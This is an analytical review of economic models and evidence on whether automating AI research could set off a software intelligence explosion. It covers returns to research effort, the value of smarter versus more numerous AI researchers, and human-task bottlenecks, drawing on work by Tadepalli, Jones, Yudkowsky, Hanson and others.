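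At the low end, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimate that pretraining improved by only 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest ones, because some algorithmic gains appear only at large scale.

Disagreements of this size also occur in image recognition. Erdil and his coauthors used a nine-month doubling time from one study, but Forethought reports that OpenAI measured a 16-month doubling time for training efficiency between 2012 and 2019. With the same growth in the number of authors, using OpenAI's figure would lower the simple ratio from 1.45 to about 0.8. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different periods, but the choice of study is enough to move the ratio across the threshold.

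Most of these studies measure training costs, not the running costs that limit an AI workforce. Running costs are easy to observe as prices, but prices also fall for other reasons. Tadepalli cites declines of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year in the price of a fixed level of performance. Part of the decline comes from cheaper hardware and changes in pricing, and part from developers spending more on training so that a smaller model can do the work. *The price of progress* (Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and Thompson, 2025) removes the hardware gains and finds a 3.2-fold yearly improvement on graduate-level science questions, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. This estimate is based on a small number of publicly available models over a short period.

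The rate at which research gets harder matters more than any other input in Tadepalli's simulation, which centres on an r of 1.07. Knowing this rate exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether software progress accelerates.

### What counts as research effort

The other half of the ratio is no more certain. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the AI sector grow by about 23 per cent a year, while headcount at AI laboratories has grown by about 140 per cent a year since ChatGPT. The first two columns of the table above use these rates, and r differs between them by a factor of more than four.

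The right measure of research effort depends on where the ideas come from. If leading companies build mainly on their own work, their own staff is the better measure, but if they rely on published research, effort should include everyone who contributes to it. Some of the growth in these companies' staff presumably comes from hiring people who already worked on AI elsewhere, so it overstates the growth in total effort. Headcount also includes staff who do no research, and the latest recruits may be less productive than existing staff.

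Erdil and colleagues warn that narrow measures of research effort grow especially fast when a field is new. Their own computer vision estimate uses such a measure. They counted people who wrote papers on both computer vision and deep learning, and the published figures imply that this number grew roughly 600-fold over ten years. Many of these people were probably vision researchers who had adopted deep learning. Counting everyone in computer vision would give slower growth in effort and a higher r.

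People are also only one of the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, experiments and AI labour into one measure by averaging their growth rates, weighting each input by its share of research spending. They use these weights because a company that divides its budget sensibly should get about the same benefit from the last dollar spent on each input. Total research spending would work equally well if it could be adjusted for changing prices, but there is no ready-made price index for AI research, where computing power gets cheaper quickly and wages don't. There are no public data on how much companies spend running AI systems for research.

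The estimate of r depends on whether research effort includes computing power. In Ho and Whitfill's figures, as Tadepalli gives them, about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing power, which grows 3.7-fold a year, and the rest on staff, which grows 2.3-fold. The weighted average is about 3.2-fold, close to the last column of the table. If A triples every year, r is 1.3 when effort means staff alone and 0.96 when it includes computing power.

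The lower figure, though, counts experiments as part of research effort. Doubling the AI workforce on a fixed stock of chips then no longer doubles effort, unless the compute needed per experiment falls at the same rate. So the threshold for acceleration is no longer r = 1, and an r slightly below 1 is further from the threshold than it appears.

Chess differs from the other fields here because its research input is the number of experiments, counted as Fishtest runs. Its r of 0.83 measures how much Stockfish improved with more testing, so it isn't directly comparable with an estimate based on headcount.

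### Bought data and growing computing power

Forethought counts better training data as an improvement in software. That is reasonable for measuring how quickly AI systems get better on given chips, but it can inflate r. Suppose a company pays thousands of specialists to write worked examples. The next model reaches the same performance with less computing power, so A rises, but the specialists probably aren't counted as researchers. If a third of the measured growth in A came from purchases like this, removing it would lower r from 1.2 to 0.8.

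Whether it should be removed depends on who could supply the data after automation. AI systems already generate some of their own training data, and improvements of that kind belong in the loop, but data that only people or physical measurements can supply does not. Cunningham and colleagues cite a more reassuring argument from the 2024 study of language models, whose researchers think that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from a given amount of data.

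Growing computing power raises a deeper doubt about the method. Staff, spending, chips and software have all grown quickly together in AI, so it is hard to tell from the record which of them caused the progress. If software improved mainly because researchers had more chips to experiment with, dividing its growth by growth in headcount would still give a plausible r, but that r would be a poor guide to what more researchers could achieve without more chips. Erdil and his coauthors would ideally use an outside event that changed research effort without otherwise affecting progress, but they couldn't find one even for chess.

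Eth and Davidson take this seriously. Past researchers could find easy improvements at each new scale of computing power, but researchers with a fixed stock of chips would run out of new scales to explore. Forethought therefore lowers its estimate for that case from 1–4 to about 0.5–2. The reduction is also a judgement, and it leaves the central question open because the new range extends about one doubling either side of 1.

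### Projecting past returns forward

An r that is accurate for the past might still be wrong for a takeoff. In computer vision, a nine-month doubling time gives about 13 doublings over ten years, or a 10,000-fold gain. A millionfold gain takes 20 doublings. With an r of 1.4, that would require cumulative effort to grow about 20,000-fold, far beyond the roughly 600-fold increase in yearly authors that the estimate covers. AI systems could also supply that effort within months, so λ would have to stay accurate for a much more sudden increase than any in the data.

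Forethought has some reasons to expect a stable relationship. If a field contains many separate problems whose difficulty varies enormously, each doubling of effort should solve a similar number of them. The prices of transistors and solar panels have followed curves of this type for decades, over several orders of magnitude. But those curves relate price to the number of units produced, not to the amount of research done. Eth and Davidson consider this one of the more plausible places where a mistaken assumption could overturn their analysis.

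The projection can also fail for reasons other than the eventual decline of r towards zero. In 2020, Stockfish's developers began using a small neural network to judge positions, and the engine's efficiency jumped. Erdil and colleagues deliberately included this jump in the data they used to fit their models, which they then tested on later results. When they left it out, the fitted models described progress as small, regular changes, and the comparison between models depended on which one happened to allow for a large surprise.

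## What greater intelligence adds to research

Dividing progress by the number of researchers treats them all as equally able. In Jones's equation, research effort R is a single number, so doubling the staff has the same effect as making the existing staff twice as good. The difference matters for takeoff because AI research could supply more researchers, faster ones or better ones, and nobody has a reliable way to work out how much of one gain is equivalent to another.

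### More researchers or better ones

Tadepalli uses Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, to illustrate the problem. If research effort simply adds up across researchers, some number of first-year computer science students must together do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The same assumption implies that enough copies of a mediocre AI system could replace an excellent one. Forethought's method of converting capability gains into doublings of efficiency also works only if some number of copies of the weaker system is equivalent to the better one.

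Tadepalli addresses this by splitting AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, its output per unit of computing power on those tasks. Running more copies raises output on the tasks AI can already do but doesn't enable it to do new ones. He admits that the original problem remains within each task, because his model treats an AI that does the task outstandingly as equivalent to one that does it adequately with little computing power. That seems reasonable when a quick test can separate good answers from bad, as with making code run faster, because many adequate attempts can make up for one clever one. It seems less reasonable for a task like deciding which of ten research directions should get most of next year's chips.

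Ord has a different objection to the standard model, which describes what he calls a labour explosion, where the number of researchers grows but their ability stays the same. Those researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and the fastest path presumably includes both kinds of improvement, so he treats the standard model as something of a lower bound. He thinks an explosion of intelligence itself has yet to be modelled.

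But the lower bound only holds if adding researchers of fixed ability continues to help. If Tadepalli is right about Radford, it might not, and the standard model could overestimate the benefit of adding copies while also leaving out gains in quality. Ord gives a related reason for doubt. Much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable answers, and he isn't sure that even unlimited computing power would make current methods succeed where there is no clear way to score the output.

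Yudkowsky informally ranks the ways to add intelligence as "quantity < (size, speed) < quality", meaning that extra minds help least, larger or faster minds help more, and better-designed minds help most. Speed ranks above quantity because one fast processor can imitate many slow ones by taking turns, but many slow ones can't always imitate a fast one, since some steps have to wait for earlier steps. Quality ranks highest because, he argues, no number of chimpanzees can match one human's intellectual output.

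Yudkowsky also disagreed with Hanson about this. Hanson modelled an economy of copied human minds and predicted that it would take between a month and a year to double. Yudkowsky thought that leaving out better minds made the forecast predictably too slow. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model didn't mean he thought it was negligible. The chimpanzee comparison shows that a larger number of minds can't make up for lower intelligence when the gap is as large as the one between species. It doesn't show how many more minds would make up for a smaller gap, such as the one between two successive AI models.

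### Brains and culture

Yudkowsky's main historical evidence is human evolution. Natural selection improved the brains of human ancestors by much the same method throughout, taking roughly 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and about 1.8 million to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. If each further gain in intelligence had needed ten times as much selection as the last, the later stages should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. Yudkowsky then imagines replacing natural selection with a mind that improves itself, so that the pressure for improvement grows with each gain. If constant pressure produced steady gains, this growing pressure should produce accelerating ones.

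He supports this with an argument about energy. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with less energy. If extra thinking is worth little, the species should evolve a smaller brain and use the saved energy elsewhere. Hominid brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better brain design must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

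Evolutionary theory also limits how small the gains could have become. A mutation that raises fitness by 3 per cent has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the entire population, and in a population of 100,000 this takes around 768 generations. With an advantage of 0.3 per cent, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent and the time rises tenfold. If the benefit of each improvement had shrunk like this, the evolution of intelligence would have almost stopped.

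This argument has several weaknesses, most of which Yudkowsky discusses. We can't measure intelligence directly from fossils, so the two intervals may cover unequal gains. Selection for intelligence probably intensified as hominids relied more on it to compete, in which case a million recent years contain more selection than a million earlier ones. The sample is also biased, since nobody is around to study the record on planets where intelligence never evolved. And evolution selects for surviving children, which is different from selecting for the ability to make discoveries.

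A more basic difficulty is deciding how much of the credit for human achievements belongs to individual intelligence. Humans are also far more numerous than chimpanzees, and they can talk and write. A Moon landing draws on centuries of other people's work, so using it as a measure greatly exaggerates the difference between one human brain and one chimpanzee brain. Hanson gives much of the credit to culture and accumulated content. If the decisive step was becoming able to build on what others know, it could happen only once, and we shouldn't expect a similar gain from making an AI more intelligent than humans.

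Yudkowsky answers that chimpanzees who could share everything they knew would probably still never understand linear algebra, so culture depends on the brains that carry it. He also doubts that humans are close to the limits of sharing. People spend years at school relearning what others know, while an AI could copy itself and all its skills. The printing press brought large gains long after speech and writing, which is hard to explain if humans had already passed the threshold. But he grants that going from no accumulation to a little might matter far more than going from a little to a lot, and that growth records provide little evidence for or against a claim about one-time gains.

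Hanson's objection seems stronger for AI systems trained on human writing. They start with much of the knowledge that culture has accumulated, so any further advantage has to come from better thinking or faster sharing. The evolutionary record is decent evidence against the view that increasing intelligence always takes exponentially more resources, but it is much weaker evidence about how much a further increase in intelligence would speed up research.

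### Chess and computer chips

Data on the chess engine Stockfish at least put numbers on the returns to computing power. Doubling the engine's efficiency adds about 99 Elo points, so each further 99 points requires another doubling of computing power. Returns therefore diminish when strength is measured in Elo points, but Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, under which a player twice as strong as an opponent has two-to-one odds of winning. A gain of 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. On that scale, about sixteen times the computing power brings ten times the strength, so returns hardly seem to diminish.

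The right scale depends on the purpose. For studying takeoff, a useful scale would measure how much more research a better system gets done, which neither measure of chess strength does.

Yudkowsky is more interested in what chess implies about software. A modern program on a ten-year-old computer beats a ten-year-old program on a modern computer, although enthusiasts put far less effort into chess programs than Intel puts into chips. Deep Rybka 3, running on a desktop processor, was rated 3,202, far above the former world champion Garry Kasparov. Kasparov had been able to compete with IBM's Deep Blue while considering about two moves a second, when Deep Blue considered many millions. In both comparisons, better methods made up for having far less computation.

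A stronger chess engine is no better than a weaker one at designing chess engines. People of unchanged ability wrote all these programs. The programs' record shows that good algorithms are valuable, but it doesn't show how much sooner a more intelligent designer would have found them. Yudkowsky wanted a model that separated computing power from the programmers' work. The later Stockfish estimate, with its r of 0.83, comes closer to this, but it varies the amount of testing, not the contributors' intelligence.

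Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, has a similar gap. Yudkowsky observes that human brains stayed the same throughout, and infers that designers whose minds improved along with the chips would have made progress faster than a steady exponential. Intel's rising research budget weakens this inference, as the 36-month example showed. He notes in reply that computing power doubled faster than the investment did, which fits the high estimates of r for hardware. That is good evidence that research effort on chips was very productive, but it doesn't separate the effect of cleverer engineers from the effect of more engineers, because the industry could only hire more.

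Intel's hiring is more informative about speed. The company spent around 17 per cent of its sales on research and could, with some difficulty, have doubled its research staff. It chose not to, which Yudkowsky takes as a sign that most of its future discoveries depended on earlier ones. Faster thinkers could speed up discoveries made in sequence, while extra staff wouldn't help much. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested another explanation, that Intel was partly waiting for discoveries made outside the company. Speeding up Intel's own engineers wouldn't have shortened that wait. Yudkowsky doesn't expect Moore's law to matter much in a takeoff anyway, since an AI could improve its algorithms without waiting for new factories.

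### An exchange rate for quality

None of these records gives a number that a model could use. Cunningham and colleagues propose a formula that at least identifies the number needed:

effective AI labour = C^γ K

K is inference compute, which determines how many AI researchers can run at once, and C is their capability. The exponent γ (gamma) measures how much a gain in capability is worth in extra researchers. A one per cent rise in C increases effective AI labour by γ per cent, as much as running γ per cent more copies would.

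The size of γ depends on the scale used for C. Cunningham and colleagues start from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, and define C as e raised to the power of that score. One more point on the index therefore multiplies C by about 2.72. Their estimate of γ is 0.15 to 0.3, which gives these equivalents:

| Gain on the index | Equivalent increase in copies if γ = 0.15 | Equivalent increase in copies if γ = 0.3 |
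|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.16-fold | 1.35-fold |
| 5 points | 2.1-fold | 4.5-fold |
| 10 points | 4.5-fold | 20-fold |

The estimate of γ relies on a trade-off between training and inference compute. Developers can often get the same performance from a model with more training or from a lesser model that uses more inference compute, for example by thinking for longer or making more attempts. Cunningham and colleagues take the size of this trade-off from a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson. They also use Epoch's data, which imply that one per cent more training compute raises C by about 6.5 per cent. In the formula, that raises effective labour by 6.5 × γ per cent, so the same work would need 6.5 × γ per cent less inference. Dividing the observed trade-off by 6.5 gives γ.

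Working backwards from γ makes the calculation easier to judge. A γ of 0.15 to 0.3 implies a trade-off of about 1 to 2, so each copy of a model trained with ten times the compute is worth roughly 9 to 90 copies of the lesser model. If better algorithms raise C just as extra training compute does, which Cunningham and colleagues assume, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency could go into a better model whose copies are each worth two to four of the old one's. In the labour explosion, the doubling would go into running twice as many copies of the old model. This gives some support to Ord's view that the labour explosion leaves out a route at least as good.

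They are weak support, though. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the estimate is out of date and that it comes from dividing one study's result by another's, when the two studies used different tasks and generations of models. It also measures how well models complete set tasks, where extra attempts can be unusually useful because someone can check the answers. If extra attempts help less with open-ended research, a better model is worth more copies than the estimate suggests.

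The formula also has the problem raised by the thousand students. Whatever the value of γ, a large enough K makes up for any shortfall in C, which implies that enough copies of GPT-2 could do the work of the best current system. A constant γ may be a fair approximation for two neighbouring models, but it becomes hard to believe as the gap between them widens.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the effect on research as a whole by multiplying γ by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. If the share were 10 per cent, one more point on the index would raise total research effort by only 1.5 to 3 per cent. AI companies don't publish the share, so even a reliable γ wouldn't be enough to calculate the effect. The productivity gains these companies report can't replace the calculation, because they reflect the whole benefit of using AI, while γ measures the benefit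 of making it slightly more capable.

### Research taste

Researchers have to share the available chips, which limits how much extra intelligence can add. In the takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, better researchers can still make more progress with a fixed number of experiments. They do this through research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Taste multiplies the progress made per experiment, so a team with twice the taste makes as much progress with 100 experiments as another team makes with 200. As AI systems in the model become more capable, their taste rises through the human range and eventually exceeds it.

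Better taste speeds up research without the duplicated effort that comes with adding researchers. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the pace of research takes sixteen times as many researchers but only four times the taste. Taste could also drive its own feedback loop. Suppose each doubling of A multiplies taste by 2^m and the number of experiments stays the same. A's growth rate is then proportional to A^(m−β), so progress accelerates if m is greater than β. In this condition, m replaces the λ of the labour explosion, and the number of researchers doesn't need to increase.

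The value of m depends on how much faster the best researchers make progress than median ones, and on how much more effective compute an AI needs to go from the level of a median researcher to that of the best. The AI Futures Project surveyed researchers at AI laboratories to estimate the first quantity. The second is largely a matter of judgement.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective compute might bring a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. They suggest that if those copies started at the level of top human experts, they would surpass that level by about three times the gap between a top expert and a median one, or one such gap for every hundredfold increase in effective compute.

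The median inputs of their own model imply that better quality makes research about four times as fast for every tenfold increase in effective training compute, and so about sixteen times as fast for a hundredfold increase. Combined with Greenblatt's estimate, this means a top expert makes progress about sixteen times as fast as a median one. That seems high for two colleagues at the same laboratory, but perhaps not for Radford and a first-year student.

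The gain from greater intelligence depends heavily on how much more productive a top expert is than a median one. With λ at 0.5, a thousand times as many copies would speed up research by a factor of 32. If a top expert is only twice as productive as a median one, three more gaps of that size would add a factor of 8, which is less than the gain from the extra copies. If a top expert is 16 times as productive, they would add a factor of about 4,100, which is far more.

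A survey can only partly narrow the range. Respondents can compare people they have worked with, but the best researchers may seem better partly because they get the best projects and the most chips. No respondent has worked with anyone three gaps above the top human researcher, and each gap beyond the human range may add more or less to research than a gap within it.

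## Research tasks that AI cannot yet do

An AI system with excellent research taste may still have to wait while people do the parts of research that it can't. The usual model of this comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. It divides production into many tasks, which machines gradually take over. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one can't fully make up for doing too little of another. As machines get better at their tasks, the ones left to people account for a growing share of the cost and eventually limit total output. Economists call this the Baumol effect. According to Tadepalli, this is why the three economists emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

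### How high the ceiling is

Tadepalli applies the task model to AI research. Suppose a laboratory has L human researchers, AI can do a share α of the research tasks, and AI labour is unlimited. The most research effort that the laboratory can supply is then

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1.

An example with ten equally demanding steps shows where the exponent comes from. AI learns to do nine of them instantly, and the researchers who used to cover all ten move to the last one, which now has ten times the staff. If the laboratory runs like an assembly line, with a different project at each step, its output depends on the slowest step, so research speeds up tenfold (σ = 0). If the laboratory instead finishes one project before starting the next, it also saves the time the other nine steps used to take. A project that took ten days now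 takes a tenth of a day, a hundredfold speed-up (σ = 0.5).

With 90 per cent of tasks automated, Tadepalli's σ of 0.61 puts the ceiling at about 370 times the original research effort. At 0.83, the top of his range, the ceiling is about 760,000 times. The human bottleneck could therefore be severe or almost irrelevant, depending on σ. Tadepalli acknowledges that nobody has estimated σ for AI research. He takes 0.61 from GATE, a model of AI automation by the research organisation Epoch AI. Such models mostly rely on evidence about how easily machines replace workers across the economy.

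### Benjamin Jones's three determinants

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models how much faster a research team with a fixed budget would make progress as its machines improved. Machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The speedup depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. Jones represents this last factor with a parameter θ and most often uses θ = −1, which is equivalent to σ = 0.5.

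In this model, making machines more productive at the tasks they already do speeds up research only a little. Machines and other non-labour inputs take about a third of research spending, so making them one per cent more productive speeds up research by about a third of one per cent, and the effect shrinks as they improve. Even if they became infinitely productive at those tasks, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. If AI did half of the non-labour work and became infinitely productive, while other inputs such as microscopes and buildings did not improve, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

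Automation alone doesn't achieve much more. If machines do half the tasks and then take over the other half, with the same average productivity as before, research again becomes 2.25 times as fast.

Research speeds up much more when productivity and automation rise together. If infinitely productive machines took over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, research would speed up fourfold. If they took over 90 per cent, it would speed up 225-fold, which exceeds the hundredfold ceiling above because it includes the 2.25-fold gain on tasks that machines already did. A tenfold speed-up requires machines to take over about half of the human tasks, however productive they are. If they take over 60 per cent, they need to be about 100 times as productive as today, and if they take over 80 per cent, about 10 times is enough. Jones concludes that even millions of artificial geniuses wouldn't transform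 a field in which they could do only a minority of the work.

Jones's best evidence for σ = 0.5 is a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median estimate close to that value. However, the study compared teams with different people, not different machines. Jones also points out that a computer can invert a matrix in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. This example doesn't show whether the bottleneck is strong or weak, because the gain could be small in either case. If such calculations were 5 per cent of an economist's tasks, doing them infinitely fast would raise the economist's output by only 11 per cent at σ = 0.5 and by 35 per cent at σ = 0.83.

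The share of tasks that AI can do is easier to measure, at least in principle. Jones points to PaperBench, a 2025 test that breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 graded tasks. The best system at the time scored 21 per cent. Replicating a paper doesn't involve choosing what to study. An average score can also mislead when tasks are complements, because one failed step may ruin the whole project.

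Jones expects the results to differ between fields. Software design may consist almost entirely of thinking tasks, whereas drug development also needs laboratory and clinical work. He also takes the abilities of machines as given, so in his model faster AI research doesn't lead to better AI.

### Why two kinds of progress are necessary

Tadepalli closes this loop. In his model, A is a general level of AI technology that determines both efficiency and capability. When A rises by one per cent, each chip supplies η per cent more AI labour, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ per cent. Research effort raises A through Charles Jones's 1995 equation, while the numbers of researchers and chips stay fixed. If X is the total AI labour, measured in human researchers, research effort is

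R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

as long as people work only on the tasks that AI can't do. Once AI can do so many tasks that its labour becomes the scarce input, people help with the automated tasks too, and R is simply L + X. The table gives R for a σ of 0.61, as a multiple of the human staff.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 100 times the human staff | AI labour 1,000 times the human staff | Unlimited AI labour |
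|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 68 | 207 | 367 |
| 99% | 101 | 959 | 134,000 |

Starting from the top left, ten times as much AI labour triples research effort, and no amount of AI labour can raise it more than about fivefold. Automating nine-tenths of the remaining human tasks raises it by only about 50%, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks. Making both changes raises it 14-fold.

The same thing happens over time. If only efficiency improves, AI labour piles up behind the human tasks. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers spreads over more and more tasks, and since ideas keep getting harder to find, progress slows. An explosion therefore has two conditions:

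- Efficiency returns: r_E = λη/β > 1
- Capability returns: r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

λ again measures duplicated effort, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The efficiency returns are r, as before, applied to the cost of running AI. The capability returns are the number of times the human ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the long run, the lower of the two returns determines whether growth speeds up.

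Research never becomes fully automated in this model, because the human share keeps shrinking without reaching zero. An explosion is still possible, since at σ = 0.61 every tenfold cut in the human share raises the ceiling 367-fold. Whether one happens depends on how fast the share shrinks.

### From task lengths to the automated share

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli uses time horizons instead. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of software and research tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Tadepalli treats tasks shorter than the horizon as automated and longer ones as human-only. The automated share is then the fraction of working hours that people spend on tasks shorter than the horizon.

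How quickly that share grows depends on how working hours divide between short and long tasks. He assumes a Pareto tail, which means that beyond some length, the share of hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). Each doubling of the horizon then automates the same fraction of the remaining human work, which is 60 per cent at his estimate of k = 1.31.

Since 2023, METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days, a growth rate of 1.93 log points a year. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of this to better software and the rest to more training compute. Training compute doesn't grow in a software intelligence explosion, so only the software part counts, which is 0.88 log points a year. Multiplying this by k gives 1.16, the rate at which the human-only share shrinks, so each year the share falls to a little under a third of its previous size. Dividing 1.16 by 1 − σ gives the rate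 at which the ceiling rises, 2.97 log points a year. Research effort, measured by staff at leading AI companies, grew by 0.86 log points a year, so the capability returns are 2.97 ÷ 0.86, or 3.45.

For efficiency, Tadepalli divides a growth rate of 0.92 by the same 0.86 and gets returns of 1.07. The 0.92 is an average of four estimates of software progress, with half the weight on the falling cost of running models at a fixed level of performance. One of the other three counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of training. It is 0.09 a year, about a tenth of the rest. Leaving it out would raise the efficiency returns to about 1.26, so the result is this near the threshold partly because Tadepalli chose to include that estimate.

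At the central values, each doubling of cumulative research effort raises AI labour 2.1-fold and the human ceiling 11-fold. To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew his six inputs 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence:

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

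The return to efficiency is lower than the return to capability in 80 per cent of draws. Tadepalli considers this result more robust than the 49 per cent. However, the median return to capability across the draws is only 2.01, which leaves less margin than 3.45 would. The median is lower mainly because the ranges for σ and k extend much further below his central values than above them.

### What the 49 per cent measures

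The 49 per cent figure is the share of draws that meet both conditions when the inputs come from ranges Tadepalli chose to span the evidence. Other reasonable ranges would give a different share, and he warns that the figure is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion.

The model's omissions could also bias the answer in either direction. It has no experimental compute, so AI researchers never have to wait for chips to test their ideas. On the other hand, it leaves out an explosion driven by research taste better than any human's. The model also doesn't apply once people are no longer needed at all.

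The 49 per cent also doesn't settle how likely a hard takeoff is, because Tadepalli counts a draw as an explosion only if growth keeps accelerating however high A rises. A draw with capability returns of 3.45, for example, counts as a failure if its efficiency returns are only 0.9. If AI does 90 per cent of tasks at the start of that draw, and AI labour is worth 1,000 times the human staff, people are the main bottleneck, and automating more of their tasks relieves it. With λ at 1, Tadepalli's equations imply that A's growth rate rises about 3.6-fold before the shortage of AI labour starts to slow it. More than a third of the draws fail on efficiency alone, and in some of them A could still grow very quickly for a while.

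### Testing the tail and the constant elasticities

The capability estimate depends on the hours having a Pareto tail, and the evidence for that is thin. If they had one, the estimate of k would be about the same wherever the tail was assumed to start. In METR's data, k more than doubles as the starting point moves from one hour to four.

| Tail starts at | Tasks above that length | Estimated k | Remaining human work automated per doubling of the horizon |
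|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 27 | 0.52 | 30% |
| 2 hours | 19 | 0.73 | 40% |
| 4 hours | 15 | 1.31 | 60% |

Tadepalli uses the four-hour figure. Fitting the same 15 tasks differently gives 1.29, and two other collections of tasks give 1.34 and 1.87. But one of those collections covers mostly occupations far from AI research, and the other comes from a study that asked programmers to contribute jobs of two hours or less.

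The estimate of 1.31 may also be too high. METR's collection has 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, but measured times for only five of them, and the longest measured time is 18.5 hours. Leaving most of the long tasks out of the sample makes them look rarer than they are, which raises the estimate of k. AI research also includes projects that take people months, and the sample has no data on how many hours go into those.

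The capability condition can hold even if the estimate of k is fairly far off. Capability returns are proportional to k, so a k of 0.52 lowers them from 3.45 to 1.37. With the other inputs at their central values, they fall below 1 only if k is under about 0.38. But more than one input could be wrong. If k is 0.52 and σ is 0, the returns are only 0.53.

A task's length may also be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Cunningham and colleagues cite company reports in which recent systems generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, yet have low pass rates on complex debugging. METR acknowledges that its tasks, unlike real work, are scored automatically, have a clearly defined scope and involve little outside context. A lengthening horizon on such tasks may therefore overstate how quickly AI is taking over research.

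The constant elasticities are harder to test because they describe AI systems that don't exist yet. In Tadepalli's model, each one per cent rise in A must shrink the human share by the same percentage, whether AI can do half of all research tasks or 99.9 per cent of them. If a core of tasks permanently resists automation, the ceiling stops rising and the acceleration has to end, though perhaps very late. With one per cent of tasks left to people, the ceiling is 134,000 times the original research effort at σ = 0.61, but only 100 times at σ = 0. The value of σ may also fall just as the human share becomes small, because the last tasks left to people could be the ones that nothing else can replace.

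### Picking the low apples

Constant elasticities also make progress smooth, whereas AI's contribution might come in bursts. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly, while AI agents pick quickly and cheaply but only up to a certain height. In the task model, research needs every task again in each period, so automating a task keeps saving labour, whereas in the apple-picking model each improvement can be found only once.

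If a share s of the apples is within the agents' reach, and H and G measure how much searching people and agents have done, the share of apples left on the tree is

s × e^(−H−G) + (1−s) × e^(−H)

Suppose a tree has 100 apples and agents can reach only the lowest 60. Agents working alone will always leave at least 40. If people first pick half the apples at every height, 30 low ones and 20 high ones remain. Agents can pick the 30 low ones, but adding more agents after that achieves nothing, and a given amount of human effort still picks the same percentage of the remaining apples as before. The agents therefore move progress forward once but do not make it permanently faster.

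If one run of an agent finds as much as a person would in a week, a second run finds much less, because the first has already taken the easy improvements. Two agents therefore add less than two people would, and an agent's measured time horizon depends on who has already worked on the problem. Cunningham and Shetty give two estimates of what agents could add to leading algorithms in March 2026, about a week of professional work and about a month, so the figure is very rough.

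Their examples mostly fit the model. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 per cent. Karpathy had missed these improvements, but they were mostly adjustments to existing settings. In a public contest to train a model to GPT-2's level as quickly as possible, 77 successive records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. Two of the AI-assisted entries each cut the time by about 1 per cent by running existing calculations more efficiently, while Muon, a training method that people devised, cut it by 21 per cent. Agents have done better on some narrower problems. For example, Google's AlphaEvolve made one of the main calculations in training its Gemini models 23 per cent faster.

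These results date from no later than spring 2026 and show how high the agents of that time could reach. Each new generation can reach higher, and the apples it picks help to build the next one. In the model, progress sustains itself if there are enough apples just above the agents' current reach. Cunningham and Shetty also state this condition in terms of time horizons: each doubling must yield enough improvements to produce more than one doubling in the next generation. If the next stretch of the tree has too few apples, progress stalls until people have picked enough higher ones to raise the agents past it.

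Nobody has measured how many improvements lie at each height, and Cunningham and Shetty call this version of their model a proof of concept. Tadepalli notes that the model treats AI labour as abundant, so a shortage of AI researchers cannot slow progress. It also assumes that pickers search blindly, although people can often tell which branches are promising.

### Gains that don't spread

A burst of progress can also end because AI improves only one part of an algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues consider an algorithm that depends on two calculations. The compute each needs adds up, so the overall efficiency A is given by 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. They suppose AI helps improve only the second calculation. If each calculation starts out using half the compute, making the second ten times as efficient raises A about 1.8-fold. Another tenfold improvement adds only 9 per cent, and A can never more than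 double. While the second calculation still uses much of the compute, the feedback could be strong enough for progress to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, since it fades unless AI starts improving the first calculation too.

Some parts of the process also have limited room for improvement. For example, a program that uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are cheap to test, such as making a finished model cheaper to run, and less with new model designs, which cost much more to test.

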